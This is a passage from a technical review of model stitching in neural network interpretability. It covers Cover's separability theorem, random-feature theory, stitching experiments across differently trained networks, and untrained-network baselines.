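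The distance between two of these centres is about 22.9, so the midpoint is 11.4 from each. Smith and colleagues added noise of size 0.1 to each coordinate. The noise has a total length of about 5.6, but its standard deviation in any one direction, including the direction from one centre to the other, is only 0.1. A point would have to stray 114 standard deviations to reach the midpoint. Smith and colleagues wrote that the clusters were likely to be highly separable but that they had not verified it. This calculation leaves little doubt that the clusters are highly separable for a connector that can use all the coordinates together.

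### How many labellings a hyperplane can fit

High dimension also helps when the points form no clusters at all. Cover (1965) is the usual reference for a theorem that counts the ways of dividing a set of points into two classes that a hyperplane can separate. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and require the hyperplane to pass through the origin. The points must be in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent, as random points almost always are. Of the $2^N$ possible labellings, the number that a hyperplane can separate is

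$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{i}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first $N$ points stays separable for at least one label of the new point. It stays separable for both labels if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since tilting the hyperplane slightly can put the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through that point removes one dimension, so there are $C(N,d-1)$ such labellings. Hence $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$, and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

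A hyperplane can separate every labelling of $N$ points in $d$ dimensions up to $N = d$, and exactly half of them at $N = 2d$. In high dimensions, the separable fraction drops abruptly around $N = 2d$. With 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 points but only about 1.5% of those of 2,100. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, described the capacity of a linear classifier as two random patterns per adjustable weight.

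If the hyperplane doesn't have to pass through the origin, $d+1$ replaces $d$ in the formula. Four points in the plane then have 14 separable labellings out of 16. For the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings give one label to one diagonally opposite pair and the other label to the other pair. This is the earlier problem of telling whether two coin flips differ.

The theorem concerns fitting labels to given points, while stitching experiments report accuracy on new images. Cover also studied new points, and called one ambiguous if hyperplanes that separate the training points can put it in different classes. For a random separable labelling, the probability of this is $C(N,d-1)/C(N,d)$. In high dimensions it stays close to 1 up to $N = 2d$, so in the range where a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling, a perfect fit leaves the labels of almost all new points undetermined.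 Beyond $N = 2d$, the probability falls as $1/(N/d - 1)$, reaching a half at three training points per dimension and a tenth at eleven.

These figures are for random labels. Cover's 1964 report leaves out "bunching according to category", which a well-trained sender provides, so it makes more sense to apply the theorem to the class centres than to the images. Ten centres in general position in a space of hundreds of dimensions are far below capacity, so a hyperplane can separate any grouping of the classes. New images get the right label because they land near their own class's centre. The number of individual images, however, can exceed capacity. For example, the ResNet-20 cut described earlier has 8,192 activations, which gives a capacity of about 16,400 points, so a linear classifier on those activations almost certainly could not fit random labels for all 50,000 training images.

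### Why untrained features work on new data

A linear readout of a network's activations can do well on test data even when the network's weights are random and it has not learned to form clusters. Random-feature theory explains how. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht (2007) sought a substitute for kernel machines that needs less computation. Kernel machines predict the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example, as measured by a function called a kernel. A common one is the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

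One version of their method draws $D$ random directions $\omega_i$ from a normal distribution and random shifts $b_i$ between 0 and $2\pi$, and computes the features

$$z_i(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\omega_i^{\top}x + b_i).$$

This is a neural network layer with random, untrained weights and a cosine nonlinearity. The inner product $z(x)^{\top}z(y)$ is an average over random directions, and its expected value is exactly $k(x,y)$. The chance that it differs from $k(x,y)$ by more than a given amount falls exponentially as $D$ grows. A linear readout of the features therefore behaves approximately like a kernel machine. Similar inputs have similar features, so they get similar outputs. This links new points to old ones, which Cover's count does not do.

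On Adult, a dataset with 32,000 examples, a linear readout with 500 random directions misclassified 14.9% of the test points, compared with 15.1% for an exact kernel machine. On Forest Cover, with 522,000 examples, the error was 11.6% with 5,000 random directions and 2.2% with the exact kernel machine. Random features that instead record an input's cell in a randomly shifted grid reduced the error to 2.2%. How well random features work therefore depends on whether the similarity they encode suits the task.

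Later theory estimates how many random features are needed. According to *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* (2017), Rahimi and Recht proved in 2008 that with $N$ training examples and $D$ random features, the extra error on unseen data, compared with the best model using the exact kernel, is at most of order $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{D}$. This suggested that one might need as many features as examples. *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (2016) showed that for ridge regression, a regularised form of linear regression, about $\sqrt{N}\log N$ features are enough under standard assumptions. For 50,000 examples that is roughly 2,400 features, ignoring constants, which is within the usual range of widths for a network layer. These guarantees compare random features with a kernel machine, so they are of little use on tasks where the kernel machine does badly.

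Other theorems are closer to the networks that people stitch because they use ReLU, the usual nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021), in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, prove that two wide enough random layers will, with high probability, make two classes linearly separable with a margin, which limits a readout's error on new data. The classes must be at least some fixed distance apart but can be intertwined in any way. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, prove that a single layer is enough. In their proof, each point needs a neuron that responds to it but not to any point of the opposite class that lies closer to the origin. A wide enough random layer is likely to contain such a neuron for every point.

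The required widths can be enormous. For 100 points in a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, with the classes at least 1 apart, Ghosal and colleagues' first bound requires about 700 billion neurons to succeed with 99% probability. The guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially with the number of points, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about new data. Both papers also prove bounds that depend on the structure of the data instead of its dimension, and these are far smaller when the data lie near a few low-dimensional surfaces.

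In practice, untrained networks do much better than these worst-case bounds. Smith and colleagues froze untrained ResNet-18 networks and trained a linear probe, a small classifier, on their representations. The probe classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly using the early layers and 83% using the last layer. A linear probe can therefore be accurate even when the network has learned nothing.

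### Where the argument breaks down

Moving class centres freely requires an unrestricted affine map, but a 1×1 convolution applies the same small matrix at every position. Each class has an average channel vector at each position, and with $C$ channels the connector can send at most $C+1$ of these vectors to arbitrary targets. In the ResNet-20 example, ten classes and 256 positions give 2,560 vectors, and the connector can send at most 33 of them to arbitrary targets. Just before the output, the network has averaged over positions, so only ten vectors remain and the argument holds again.

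This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Smith and colleagues stitched random clusters into a ResNet-18 at a cut with 64 channels and 49 positions, even though the connector could place only 65 of 490 vectors. The receiver doesn't need one exact grid of activations, and its later layers can combine weak evidence from many positions. In VGG19, an older architecture, a cut with 64 channels and 1,024 positions gave mixed results, and one receiver reached only 40 to 80% accuracy over repeated attempts. Smith and colleagues suggest that the larger grids may make stitching harder, or that the shortcuts between layers in a ResNet may make it easier.

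The restriction may also explain a drop in accuracy that they attribute to the clusters becoming less separable. When they raised the noise in each coordinate from 0.5 to 1.0, the accuracy of a stitch into a digit classifier fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. Given how they generated the clusters, the midpoint between two centres should still be about eight standard deviations from each centre even at this noise level, so an unrestricted linear classifier would make almost no mistakes. But a 1×1 convolution can't add up the evidence across positions, so the receiver has to do it, and the receiver never trained on such data.

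Even an unrestricted affine map is limited when there are many classes and few dimensions. Suppose four classes have their centres at the corners of a square in the plane, and the receiver assigns one quadrant to each class. The square's diagonals share a midpoint, and an affine map preserves this, so it can't send diagonally opposite centres to neighbouring quadrants. Of the 24 ways to assign the classes to quadrants, only the eight that keep opposite corners opposite are possible. In this case, a successful stitch does give evidence of how the sender arranges its classes. Language models are closer to this case. GPT-2 small has 768 activations per token and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an affine map could freely place the centres of at most 769 possible next tokens. The good affine stitches between GPT-2 models must therefore rely on more agreement between the models' layouts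 than the ten-class argument requires.

Finally, the clusters may overlap. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined how the activations of nine language models distinguish correct from incorrect answers. After projection onto a few informative directions, a boundary between the two class means did about as well as a trained linear probe. Giving each class two or three centres made the results worse, so one centre per class describes these activations well. But when the raw activations were projected onto the difference between the means, a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one only 72 to 91% of the time, depending on the model. Using an affine map to move the centres further apart doesn't help, because the map stretches the noise as well.

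## Stitching networks trained on different cues, tasks or data

If a connector only has to move clusters of activations to where the receiver classifies them correctly, it should also work between networks that formed their clusters from quite different evidence. Smith and colleagues tested this by training networks on data that controlled which cues they used. Two of them had already argued in a workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Smith and Marcu, 2024), that two networks can produce the same output while representing very different information.

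A successful stitch can hide shortcut learning, which networks are prone to because training tends to settle on simple rules. Suppose a hospital stitches a new X-ray classifier to one it trusts, to check that the two work alike. If the new classifier only recognises the scanner used for the sickest patients, and the stitch still succeeds, the hospital won't find out that the classifier relies on a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists systematic bias and harm to patients among the consequences of such shortcuts.

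### Colour and shape

The main experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with coloured backgrounds. In what Smith and colleagues call the correlated images, every digit has its own colour (0 is always on red, 1 always on green), so either cue gives the label. The colours vary by 10% from image to image, which stops a network from memorising exact values. They trained ResNet-18 networks on four versions of the data:

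- The correlated network trained on the correlated images and could use either cue.
- The digit network saw digits on random backgrounds and had to name the digit, so colour could not help it.
- The colour network saw the same kind of image but had to name the colour, so shape could not help it.
- The colour-only network saw plain patches of colour with no digit at all.

The connector was a 1×1 convolution with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each channel) on either side. Smith and colleagues trained and tested it on the correlated images, assuming this is the dataset a researcher would have. They cut the networks at five points, and at every cut the digit network was more accurate with each of the senders than it was when intact. The table gives percentages for the earliest cut, averaged over five initialisations.

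| Network | Intact | As sender into the digit network | As receiver from the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| Digit | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Colour | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Colour-only | 68.6 | 99.9 | 98.5 |

By the usual criterion, then, a network that learned to ignore shape is fully compatible with one that learned to ignore colour.

The table is also evidence against reading a negative penalty as proof of a better sender. The colour-only sender improves the digit network from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the digit sender improves the colour-only network from 68.6% to 98.5%, so on that reading each representation would have to be better than the other. Part of the explanation is that neither receiver had trained on the correlated images, and the colour-only network had never been trained on digits at all. A connector trained on the correlated images can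 make up for the receiver's lack of training on them. Stitching the digit network to itself produces 1.7 of the 2.1 points it gains with the colour-only sender.

What Smith and colleagues call leakage could explain these results. The colour network's early layers may pass on the outlines of the digits even though its late layers never use them. The sender would then contain the receiver's cue, and the successful stitch would correctly indicate this.

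They first checked this by measuring feature rank, the number of independent directions in which a set of activations varies. They collected the activations just after the receiver's first layer, computed the singular values of their covariance matrix, and counted those above a thousandth of the largest. For cuts before the second and third residual blocks, the digit sender and the correlated sender gave clearly different ranks, although both stitches succeeded. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the receiver does not process the two senders' representations equivalently. They add that equal ranks would not have shown that the processing was equivalent.

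The rank evidence is weak, though. Stitching the digit network to itself also changed the rank, even though the sender and receiver contain exactly the same information. A connector can change the rank just by rescaling activations. For example, a direction with a hundredth of the largest variance counts towards the rank, but if the connector shrinks the activations in that direction tenfold, their variance falls to a ten-thousandth of the largest and the direction no longer counts.

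The second check rules out leaked shape information by removing the digits altogether. Smith and colleagues took the colour-only network as sender and a network trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST as receiver, and they trained and tested the connector on plain colour patches. The connector had to make the receiver classify red as "0", green as "1", and so on. The receiver's accuracy was 99.0% on its own digits, and the stitched network's accuracy on the colour patches was 100% at every cut.

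Other architectures gave similar but less uniform results. In VGG19, most of the differently biased senders matched or improved on the digit network at every cut. In a small network modelled on LeNet, an early digit classifier, a sender trained on colour patches reached about 77% at the first two cuts but 98% and 97% at the next two, compared with a reference accuracy of 88%.

Using a simpler connector did not help tell the networks apart either. Smith and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which pushes the connector's weights towards zero, and stitched a colour network into a digit network and into itself. With a mild penalty, both stitches reached at least 99.9% accuracy at all six cuts. With a penalty ten times stronger, accuracy became erratic, but at four of the six cuts the colour network still did better when stitched into the digit network than into itself. When the penalty was made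 ten times stronger again, even the self-stitch failed at most cuts.

### Random clusters and shifted labels

Stitching can succeed without a sender network. Smith and colleagues drew ten random points in the receiver's activation space, one per class, scattered 6,000 training examples around each, and trained a connector from these artificial activations into the digit network. The stitched network reached full compatibility. They then did the same with 1,000 random clusters and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose own accuracy is 76.1%. When stitched before the first block, the network classified 4.8% of the test points correctly. Accuracy was 4.1% before the second block, 96.6% before the third and 100% at every later cut.

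Smith and colleagues suggest that the two failures may be due to short training, since they trained every connector in this group for 20 passes through the data without tuning. A 1×1 connector also has the fewest channels in the early layers. Fewer clusters made the task easier. With only two, the stitch into the ImageNet network reached 100% after one pass.

A further experiment tested whether clustering explains the successes by adding noise to spread the clusters out. With a digit receiver, the stitched network's accuracy fell, as described earlier, from above the receiver's own 98% to below it. With a colour-only receiver, it fell by nearly the same amount, from 99.8% to 96.6%. Changing the noise level can therefore make the stitching penalty positive, negative or zero, even though the activations never represented anything. This supports the view that the penalty depends on how tidy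 the clusters are for the connector and receiver together.

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues cut a single greyscale digit classifier, joined it to itself, and trained the connector with every label moved up by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as "8". This worked at the later cuts but always reduced accuracy somewhat at the early ones, and the curves looked much the same for every nonzero shift. With networks trained on colour patches, the shift sometimes worked perfectly even at the earliest cut.

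This experiment shows that the connector need not preserve meaning. The network's activations for a 7 and an 8 must differ in content, or it could not tell the digits apart, yet the connector turns the sender's activations for a 7 into a working substitute for the receiver's activations for an 8. A successful stitch is therefore no evidence that the connector has matched activations that mean the same thing. Because the sender and receiver are the same network here, the experiment can't show that stitching overlooks a difference between two networks.

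### ImageNet, stylised images and birdsong

Smith and colleagues then used larger networks, all ResNet-50s. One pair was a standard ImageNet network and a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, in which an algorithm repaints each photograph in the style of a painting so that local texture no longer indicates the class. In another experiment, the receiver was a network trained to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms (pictures of sound) of their songs, and the sender was the ImageNet network. They trained the connector on photographs from the first ten ImageNet classes, which in the standard ordering are seven kinds of fish and three birds.

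In each case the connector trained on the sender's kind of data. The table gives the percentage of correct first guesses.

| Sender into receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer | Intact receiver, sender's data | Intact receiver, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 56.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 7.2 | 76.1 |
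| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 6.6 | 78.0 |

Smith and colleagues judged success against the higher of the two intact networks' accuracies. By that standard, the ImageNet network stitches successfully into the Stylized one from the third block on, the birdsong stitch succeeds only at the last layer, and the Stylized network never stitches successfully into the ImageNet one. Every stitch in the table succeeds when judged against the lower accuracy.

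Neither bar is very informative, because all three rows follow the same pattern. At the first cut, the stitched network's accuracy is close to the receiver's accuracy on the sender's data without stitching. At the last cut, it approaches the sender's own accuracy (74.3% compared with 76.1% for the ImageNet network, and 49.2% compared with 56.2% for the Stylized network). Stitching Stylized into ImageNet was therefore almost certain to fail, because the bar was 76.1% and the sender alone classifies only 56.2% of stylised images correctly. Smith and colleagues also attribute the failure mainly to the sender's weakness, and note that a better-trained Stylized network might stitch successfully.

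The 88.4% birdsong result came from a stitch at the last layer, which is only a linear readout of the sender's features. The score therefore measures how well an ImageNet network separates ten of its own classes, and a receiver trained on anything else with ten outputs would probably have done as well. The score was 46.2% when the stitch was before the fourth block, where the birdsong network's own processing would have mattered more.

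The description of the ImageNet and Stylized networks as relying on texture and shape is also disputed. It comes from a 2019 experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues showed networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that ImageNet networks mostly went by the texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture in those images also covered the background and carried some colour and outline with it. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 83% when they shuffled large patches to disrupt overall shape, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches, which destroys local shape.

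If Burgert and colleagues are right, the ImageNet network relies mostly on local shape. It still relies on something the stylised images lack, since it recognises only 7.2% of them, while the Stylized network recognises 56.2%. The two networks therefore use different cues, however those cues are described.

### Autoencoders

The remaining experiment used autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image, here into 128 numbers, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) to a decoder trained on handwritten digits, and did the same with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10.

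No digit is the correct match for a coat, so the connector was trained in two ways. The first method pairs classes, such as bags with 0 and coats with 1, and then pairs images at random within them. This gave blurry digits, probably because the best output under random pairing is an average of all the digits in the class. The second method uses no labels. For each batch, an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing between the connector's outputs and the codes of real digits that has the smallest total distance, and training then reduces that distance. This gave clearer digits.

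These results, which Smith and colleagues judged by eye, are the weakest of the set. The decoder learned only to draw digits, so it will draw something digit-like from any connector output that falls among the codes of real digits, even if the digit has no useful relation to the garment.

### The objection about changed tasks

A defender of stitching can reply that most of these experiments are not stitching tests in the usual sense, where the connector learns the receiver's own task. Here it learned to make a digit classifier identify colours, a birdsong classifier identify fish, and an ImageNet classifier sort random points. A greyscale digit network presumably can do no better than guess on colour patches, so the stitching penalty would be very negative. Read literally, that would correctly indicate that the colour sender's early layers serve this task better than the receiver's own. Smith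 and colleagues avoid this weak baseline by using the receiver's accuracy on its own task, but this compares scores on two different tasks, one of which may be much easier.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from the original setting. They say they had to, because they cannot rule out that the sender leaks the receiver's cue as long as the images contain it, and removing the cue changes the task. They also say that they base their claims on the controlled digit experiments and offer the larger ones only as support.

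The reply is valid but limited. The changed-task experiments refute the assumption that a linear connector is too weak to get correct answers from a receiver unless the sender supplies the receiver's features. They don't show how often a connector succeeds without those features in ordinary stitching, where it trains on the receiver's own task and the images contain the receiver's cue.

The experiments with the correlated images come closer to answering that. Both cues are present, the labels are correct for both networks, and the intact digit network classifies 97.8% of the images correctly. Their weakness is leakage. A test on images whose colour and digit disagree would have shown which cue the stitched network uses, but Smith and colleagues report only feature rank and accuracy on correlated images.

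Athanasiadis and colleagues used an ordinary CIFAR-10 network as the receiver. One of their senders had trained on CIFAR-10 images with added pixels whose colour gave away the class, and it relied on them so heavily that it did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images. The receiver did about equally well with and without the pixels. The researchers trained the connector on images with the pixels, so each network had its usual cue and the receiver was doing the task it had trained for.

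They measured success by how closely the stitched network's class probabilities agreed with the receiver's on each image. In the deep layers, agreement was high whether they trained the connector on the correct labels, on the receiver's outputs, or by direct matching. Because direct matching also succeeded, training on labels cannot be the only explanation. If both networks have gathered the images into the same ten groups, a regression from one network's activations to the other's will find those groups too. With other architectures, some stitches reached high agreement only at the last layer before the output. When Athanasiadis and colleagues made the connector preserve the sender's invariances, agreement between these two networks quickly fell to chance.

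They also found that a connector can exploit a cue that neither network has used. They stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the same CIFAR-10 receiver, using images with class-specific pixel patterns that were new to both. When they swapped the patterns between classes at test time, agreement with the receiver dropped, so the stitched network had been relying on the patterns. This effect appeared with every way of training the connector under standard stitching, and was strongest when each class had its pixels in a fixed place. It also appeared, much more weakly, between two networks trained on the same task. Any dataset with an unnoticed shortcut could therefore raise stitching scores.

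In an older experiment that also followed the usual protocol, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched an ImageNet network into a network trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Both were Inception networks, and they trained the connector on the receiver's task. The stitched network kept 99.8% of the receiver's accuracy at the earliest cut and 97.0% at the latest. They called it notable that the CelebA network's highest layers could reuse ImageNet features with a drop of only 3%.

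They warn that the drop is larger than it looks, because for most of the attributes one answer is much more common than the other. Always giving the more common answer is right 80.5% of the time, which is 87.6% of the receiver's accuracy of 91.9%. Only the remaining 12.4% reflects what the receiver learned about faces. The stitched network retains 98% of that margin at the earliest cut and 76% at the latest. With direct matching, it retains 64% at the latest cut and less than half at the worst one. Two CelebA networks stitched to each other lost almost nothing at any cut, so stitching did detect the change of training data here, if accuracy is measured from the 80.5% baseline.

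Under the usual protocol, the well-supported result is that networks relying on different cues can stitch almost perfectly in their late layers when the task has few classes and both cues are present in the data. This is narrower than the stitches from birdsong and random noise suggest. The evidence for early layers comes mainly from the coloured digits, where leakage remains possible.

### Convergence on one representation

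Huh and colleagues propose that networks converge on a shared model of reality. Smith and colleagues strongly disagree that their results could reflect such convergence, since it is hard to see what reality ImageNet photographs, birdsong and random clusters have in common. They do not claim that convergence is false. It would allow networks to be stitched together, but some networks that have not converged can be stitched too.

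A successful stitch is stronger evidence of convergence when success would have been unlikely without convergence. A stitch at a late cut in a ten-class task was likely to succeed anyway, so its success is very weak evidence. Success is stronger evidence with 1,000 classes and an early cut, where random clusters scored under 5%. Not every sender would have produced the small penalties that Bansal and colleagues found throughout their ImageNet networks. But the random clusters contained no trace of an image, and early layers that merely preserve most of the picture might do much better without having converged on anything deeper.

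Stitches between vision and language networks are also harder to dismiss. Huh and colleagues cite work in which a single linear map from a vision network into a language model was enough to produce good image captions. A connector can map each of ten classes to a convenient target, but it cannot do this for every scene when many scenes each need a different caption. Smith and colleagues accept that shared concepts are an intuitive explanation in that case, but object to extending that explanation to alignment between tasks and modalities in general.

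Huh and colleagues base their argument mainly on how examples are arranged within each representation. They compared 78 vision networks by measuring how much an image's nearest neighbours in one network overlap with its nearest neighbours in another, and found more overlap among the more capable networks. High overlap is harder to achieve than a successful stitch. Suppose two networks group 10,000 images into the same ten classes of 1,000 but arrange the images within each class in unrelated ways. An affine connector may join the networks perfectly, but their lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours will overlap by only about 1%.

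More recent work has narrowed the claim here too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the examples. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared. Networks still agreed significantly on which examples are neighbours, even between images and text, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

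## Untrained networks as a baseline

Researchers who use stitching often check the connector by replacing one of the trained networks with an untrained one, whose weights are still at their random initial values. This serves as a null baseline because an untrained network has no learned features to share. If the stitch still succeeds, the connector and the remaining trained layers can do the task without shared features, so success between two trained networks is weak evidence that they share any.

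### Random senders and random receivers

The usual baseline connects a randomly initialized sender to a trained receiver. It is meant to test whether the connector and the receiver's late layers can classify images without a trained sender.

A random sender can retain all the Shannon information about its input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the activations of an untrained transformer almost surely determine its input, if one ignores rounding. An unrestricted connector could then recover the input and stitch perfectly. A high penalty therefore means only that the permitted connectors can't convert the information into a form the receiver can use.

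The reverse design joins a trained sender to a random receiver, to test whether the receiver's trained layers matter. Just before the output, they don't. After the last block of a ResNet, the receiver only averages over positions and applies one linear layer $W$. If the connector multiplies the channels at each position by a matrix $S$, the output is

$$W S \bar z + \text{constants},$$

where $\bar z$ is the sender's average activation. The rows of a random $W$ are almost surely linearly independent, so the result that Insulla and colleagues proved for linear heads applies, and $S$ can make $WS$ equal to any matrix. At this cut, an untrained receiver allows the same best score as a trained one, namely that of a linear classifier on the sender's averaged features.

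If both networks are random, the connector is the only trained part, but the score can still be far above chance. At the last cut, the score is again that of a linear classifier, this time on random features. In the probing experiment described earlier, such a classifier got 83% of handwritten digits right from the last layer of an untrained ResNet-18, so two untrained networks stitched there should do about as well. The baseline depends on the data, so a low score for untrained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs is little evidence that they would also score low on digits.

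### Controls in image classifiers

Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained ResNet-18 into one trained on CIFAR-10, and ran the same control on ImageNet. The stitching penalty was low at early layers and high at later ones. They took the high penalties to confirm that their connector was aligning representations rather than learning the task.

They took the low penalties to mean that the early layers of a trained network behave much like random ones, and noted that CKA shows the same trend. Early layers, trained or random, may also preserve most of the information in the image, which the receiver's many remaining layers can then use. Either way, a low penalty between two trained networks at an early cut is poor evidence that training gave them the same features, since an untrained sender gets a low penalty there too.

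Bansal and colleagues also trained senders on CIFAR-10 after replacing 10%, 50% or all of the labels with random ones. Through the first half of the network, the senders with 10% and 50% random labels worked as well as the receiver's own layers, but the sender with only random labels did not. That sender is more like an ordinary trained network than an untrained network is, because it has the same architecture and was trained in the same way on the same images. Its failure suggests that training on the images is not enough for a sender to work as well as the receiver's own layers when the labels are unrelated to the images.

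*Model Stitching* reports controls on a larger scale, with 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers. The trained versions classified more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the untrained versions about 10%, which is chance. The researchers stitched every ordered pair of networks, connecting each block of the sender to each block of the receiver. The blocks often differed in resolution, so some connectors were convolutions with 2×2 or 4×4 filters. A 4×4 filter has 16 times as many weights as a 1×1 filter, so it was more important to check that the connectors weren't too powerful.

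Accuracy with a random network was low for most pairs of blocks. The exceptions were random senders when both cuts were near the input, and random receivers when both were near the output. The paper suggests that a connector can easily undo a few random layers near the input, and that the random-receiver case is analogous. A more exact explanation for random receivers is that stitching near the output approaches a linear readout of a trained sender.

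The control also counts against comparing representations by fine-tuning, in which the receiver's late layers train along with the connector. Bansal and colleagues froze the first layers of an untrained ResNet-164, then reinitialised and trained the layers after the cut. They report that this can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one, because the later layers have enough freedom to perform well whatever the quality of the frozen ones. They tested retraining from scratch rather than fine-tuning of a trained receiver, but fine-tuning would probably be at least as lenient because a trained receiver would start from a better position.

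### A receiver that was not untrained

Csiszárik and colleagues write in their appendix that even the highest layers of "the randomly initialized CelebA network" can reuse ImageNet features, with a relative drop in accuracy of only 3%. This looks like a failure of the random-receiver control. If the receiver had really been untrained, its late layers would have been irrelevant to the result.

But they describe the receiver as trained on CelebA and measure the drop in accuracy relative to the intact receiver. "Randomly initialized" evidently means that its training started from random weights. The result therefore belongs with those from stitching networks trained on different data.

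### Untrained image encoders and a language model

Huh and colleagues cite an image-captioning result from *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) as evidence of convergence. That experiment included a proper control. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, then used captioned photographs to train one linear map that turns the encoder's activations into vectors GPT-J receives in place of words.

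They used three trained encoders. BEIT had learned to fill in hidden parts of images, NFRN50 to classify images, and CLIP to match images with captions. They also tested a version of BEIT fine-tuned to classify images, and untrained versions of BEIT and NFRN50. In the table, CIDEr-D measures how well a caption's wording matches captions people wrote. The last column gives accuracy in answering questions about images after four worked examples.

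| Image encoder | CIDEr-D | Caption names the right animal | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 37.0% |
| NFRN50, untrained | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| BEIT, untrained | 5.2 | | |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NFRN50 | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT, fine-tuned | 51.0 | | |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |

Untrained encoders are an effective control for captioning, because a linear map and a capable language model can't describe a picture from random features. Merullo and colleagues did not control for the number of vectors that GPT-J receives per image, which varied between encoders. This number seems to matter little for untrained encoders, since NFRN50 supplies 2 vectors and BEIT 196, yet their scores are nearly the same.

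On questions about images, overall accuracy differs little between trained and untrained encoders. The trained NFRN50 scores less than 2 points higher than the untrained one, and BEIT scores lower than GPT-J does without an image. GPT-J can guess many answers from the wording. On questions that begin "is the", it scored 64.1% without an image and 64.6% with the trained NFRN50. But on questions that begin "what animal is", the untrained NFRN50 got 10.8% right, the trained one 28.6% and CLIP 63.6%. Averaging over easy and hard questions can therefore hide a difference between trained and untrained encoders.

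Merullo and colleagues conclude that vision and language models have structurally similar concepts. Comparison with untrained encoders can't establish this, because those encoders also lack linearly separable categories. In a plot of encodings of animal photographs, those from the untrained NFRN50 mostly overlap in one cluster, whereas those from the trained NFRN50 and CLIP form tight clusters by species. When linear probes could identify a kind of object from an encoder's activations, the captions generally mentioned it.

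The two trained versions of BEIT are better matched for comparison, because they have the same architecture and give GPT-J the same number of vectors. Training BEIT without labels raised the caption score by 17 points, and fine-tuning it to classify images raised it by another 29. Merullo and colleagues attribute the second gain to the linguistic information in the class labels. A simpler explanation fits the gain equally well: the map works better when the encoder has already separated the categories that captions mention.

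A trained encoder sometimes scores only slightly higher than an untrained baseline. In *Language Quantized AutoEncoders* (2023), a trained image encoder with a linear map into a language model averaged 11.7% on a few-shot classification test. The paper's own system averaged 10.7% before training and 54.0% after. The comparison is rough because the two systems work differently, but without the untrained score, one might have taken the 11.7% as evidence that the linear map transferred information.

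### Random baselines elsewhere in interpretability

Recent work on other interpretability methods has shown how much a random baseline's result depends on its design. Sutter and colleagues studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher trains a map that locates the algorithm's variables in the network's activations, copies a variable's value from one input's activations into another's, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

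The test was applied to language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". A model with 410 million parameters began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps. With a nonlinear map of eight layers, the test gave a nearly perfect score at every stage of training, even with the initial random weights. With a linear map, the score rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

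The same untrained network can therefore pass or fail depending on the map. This supports using linear connectors in stitching, but the analogy is incomplete. A stitching connector feeds into the receiver's trained nonlinear layers, so the full system that processes the sender's activations is nonlinear. An earlier cut leaves more of these layers after the connector, which is consistent with the success of random senders near the input.

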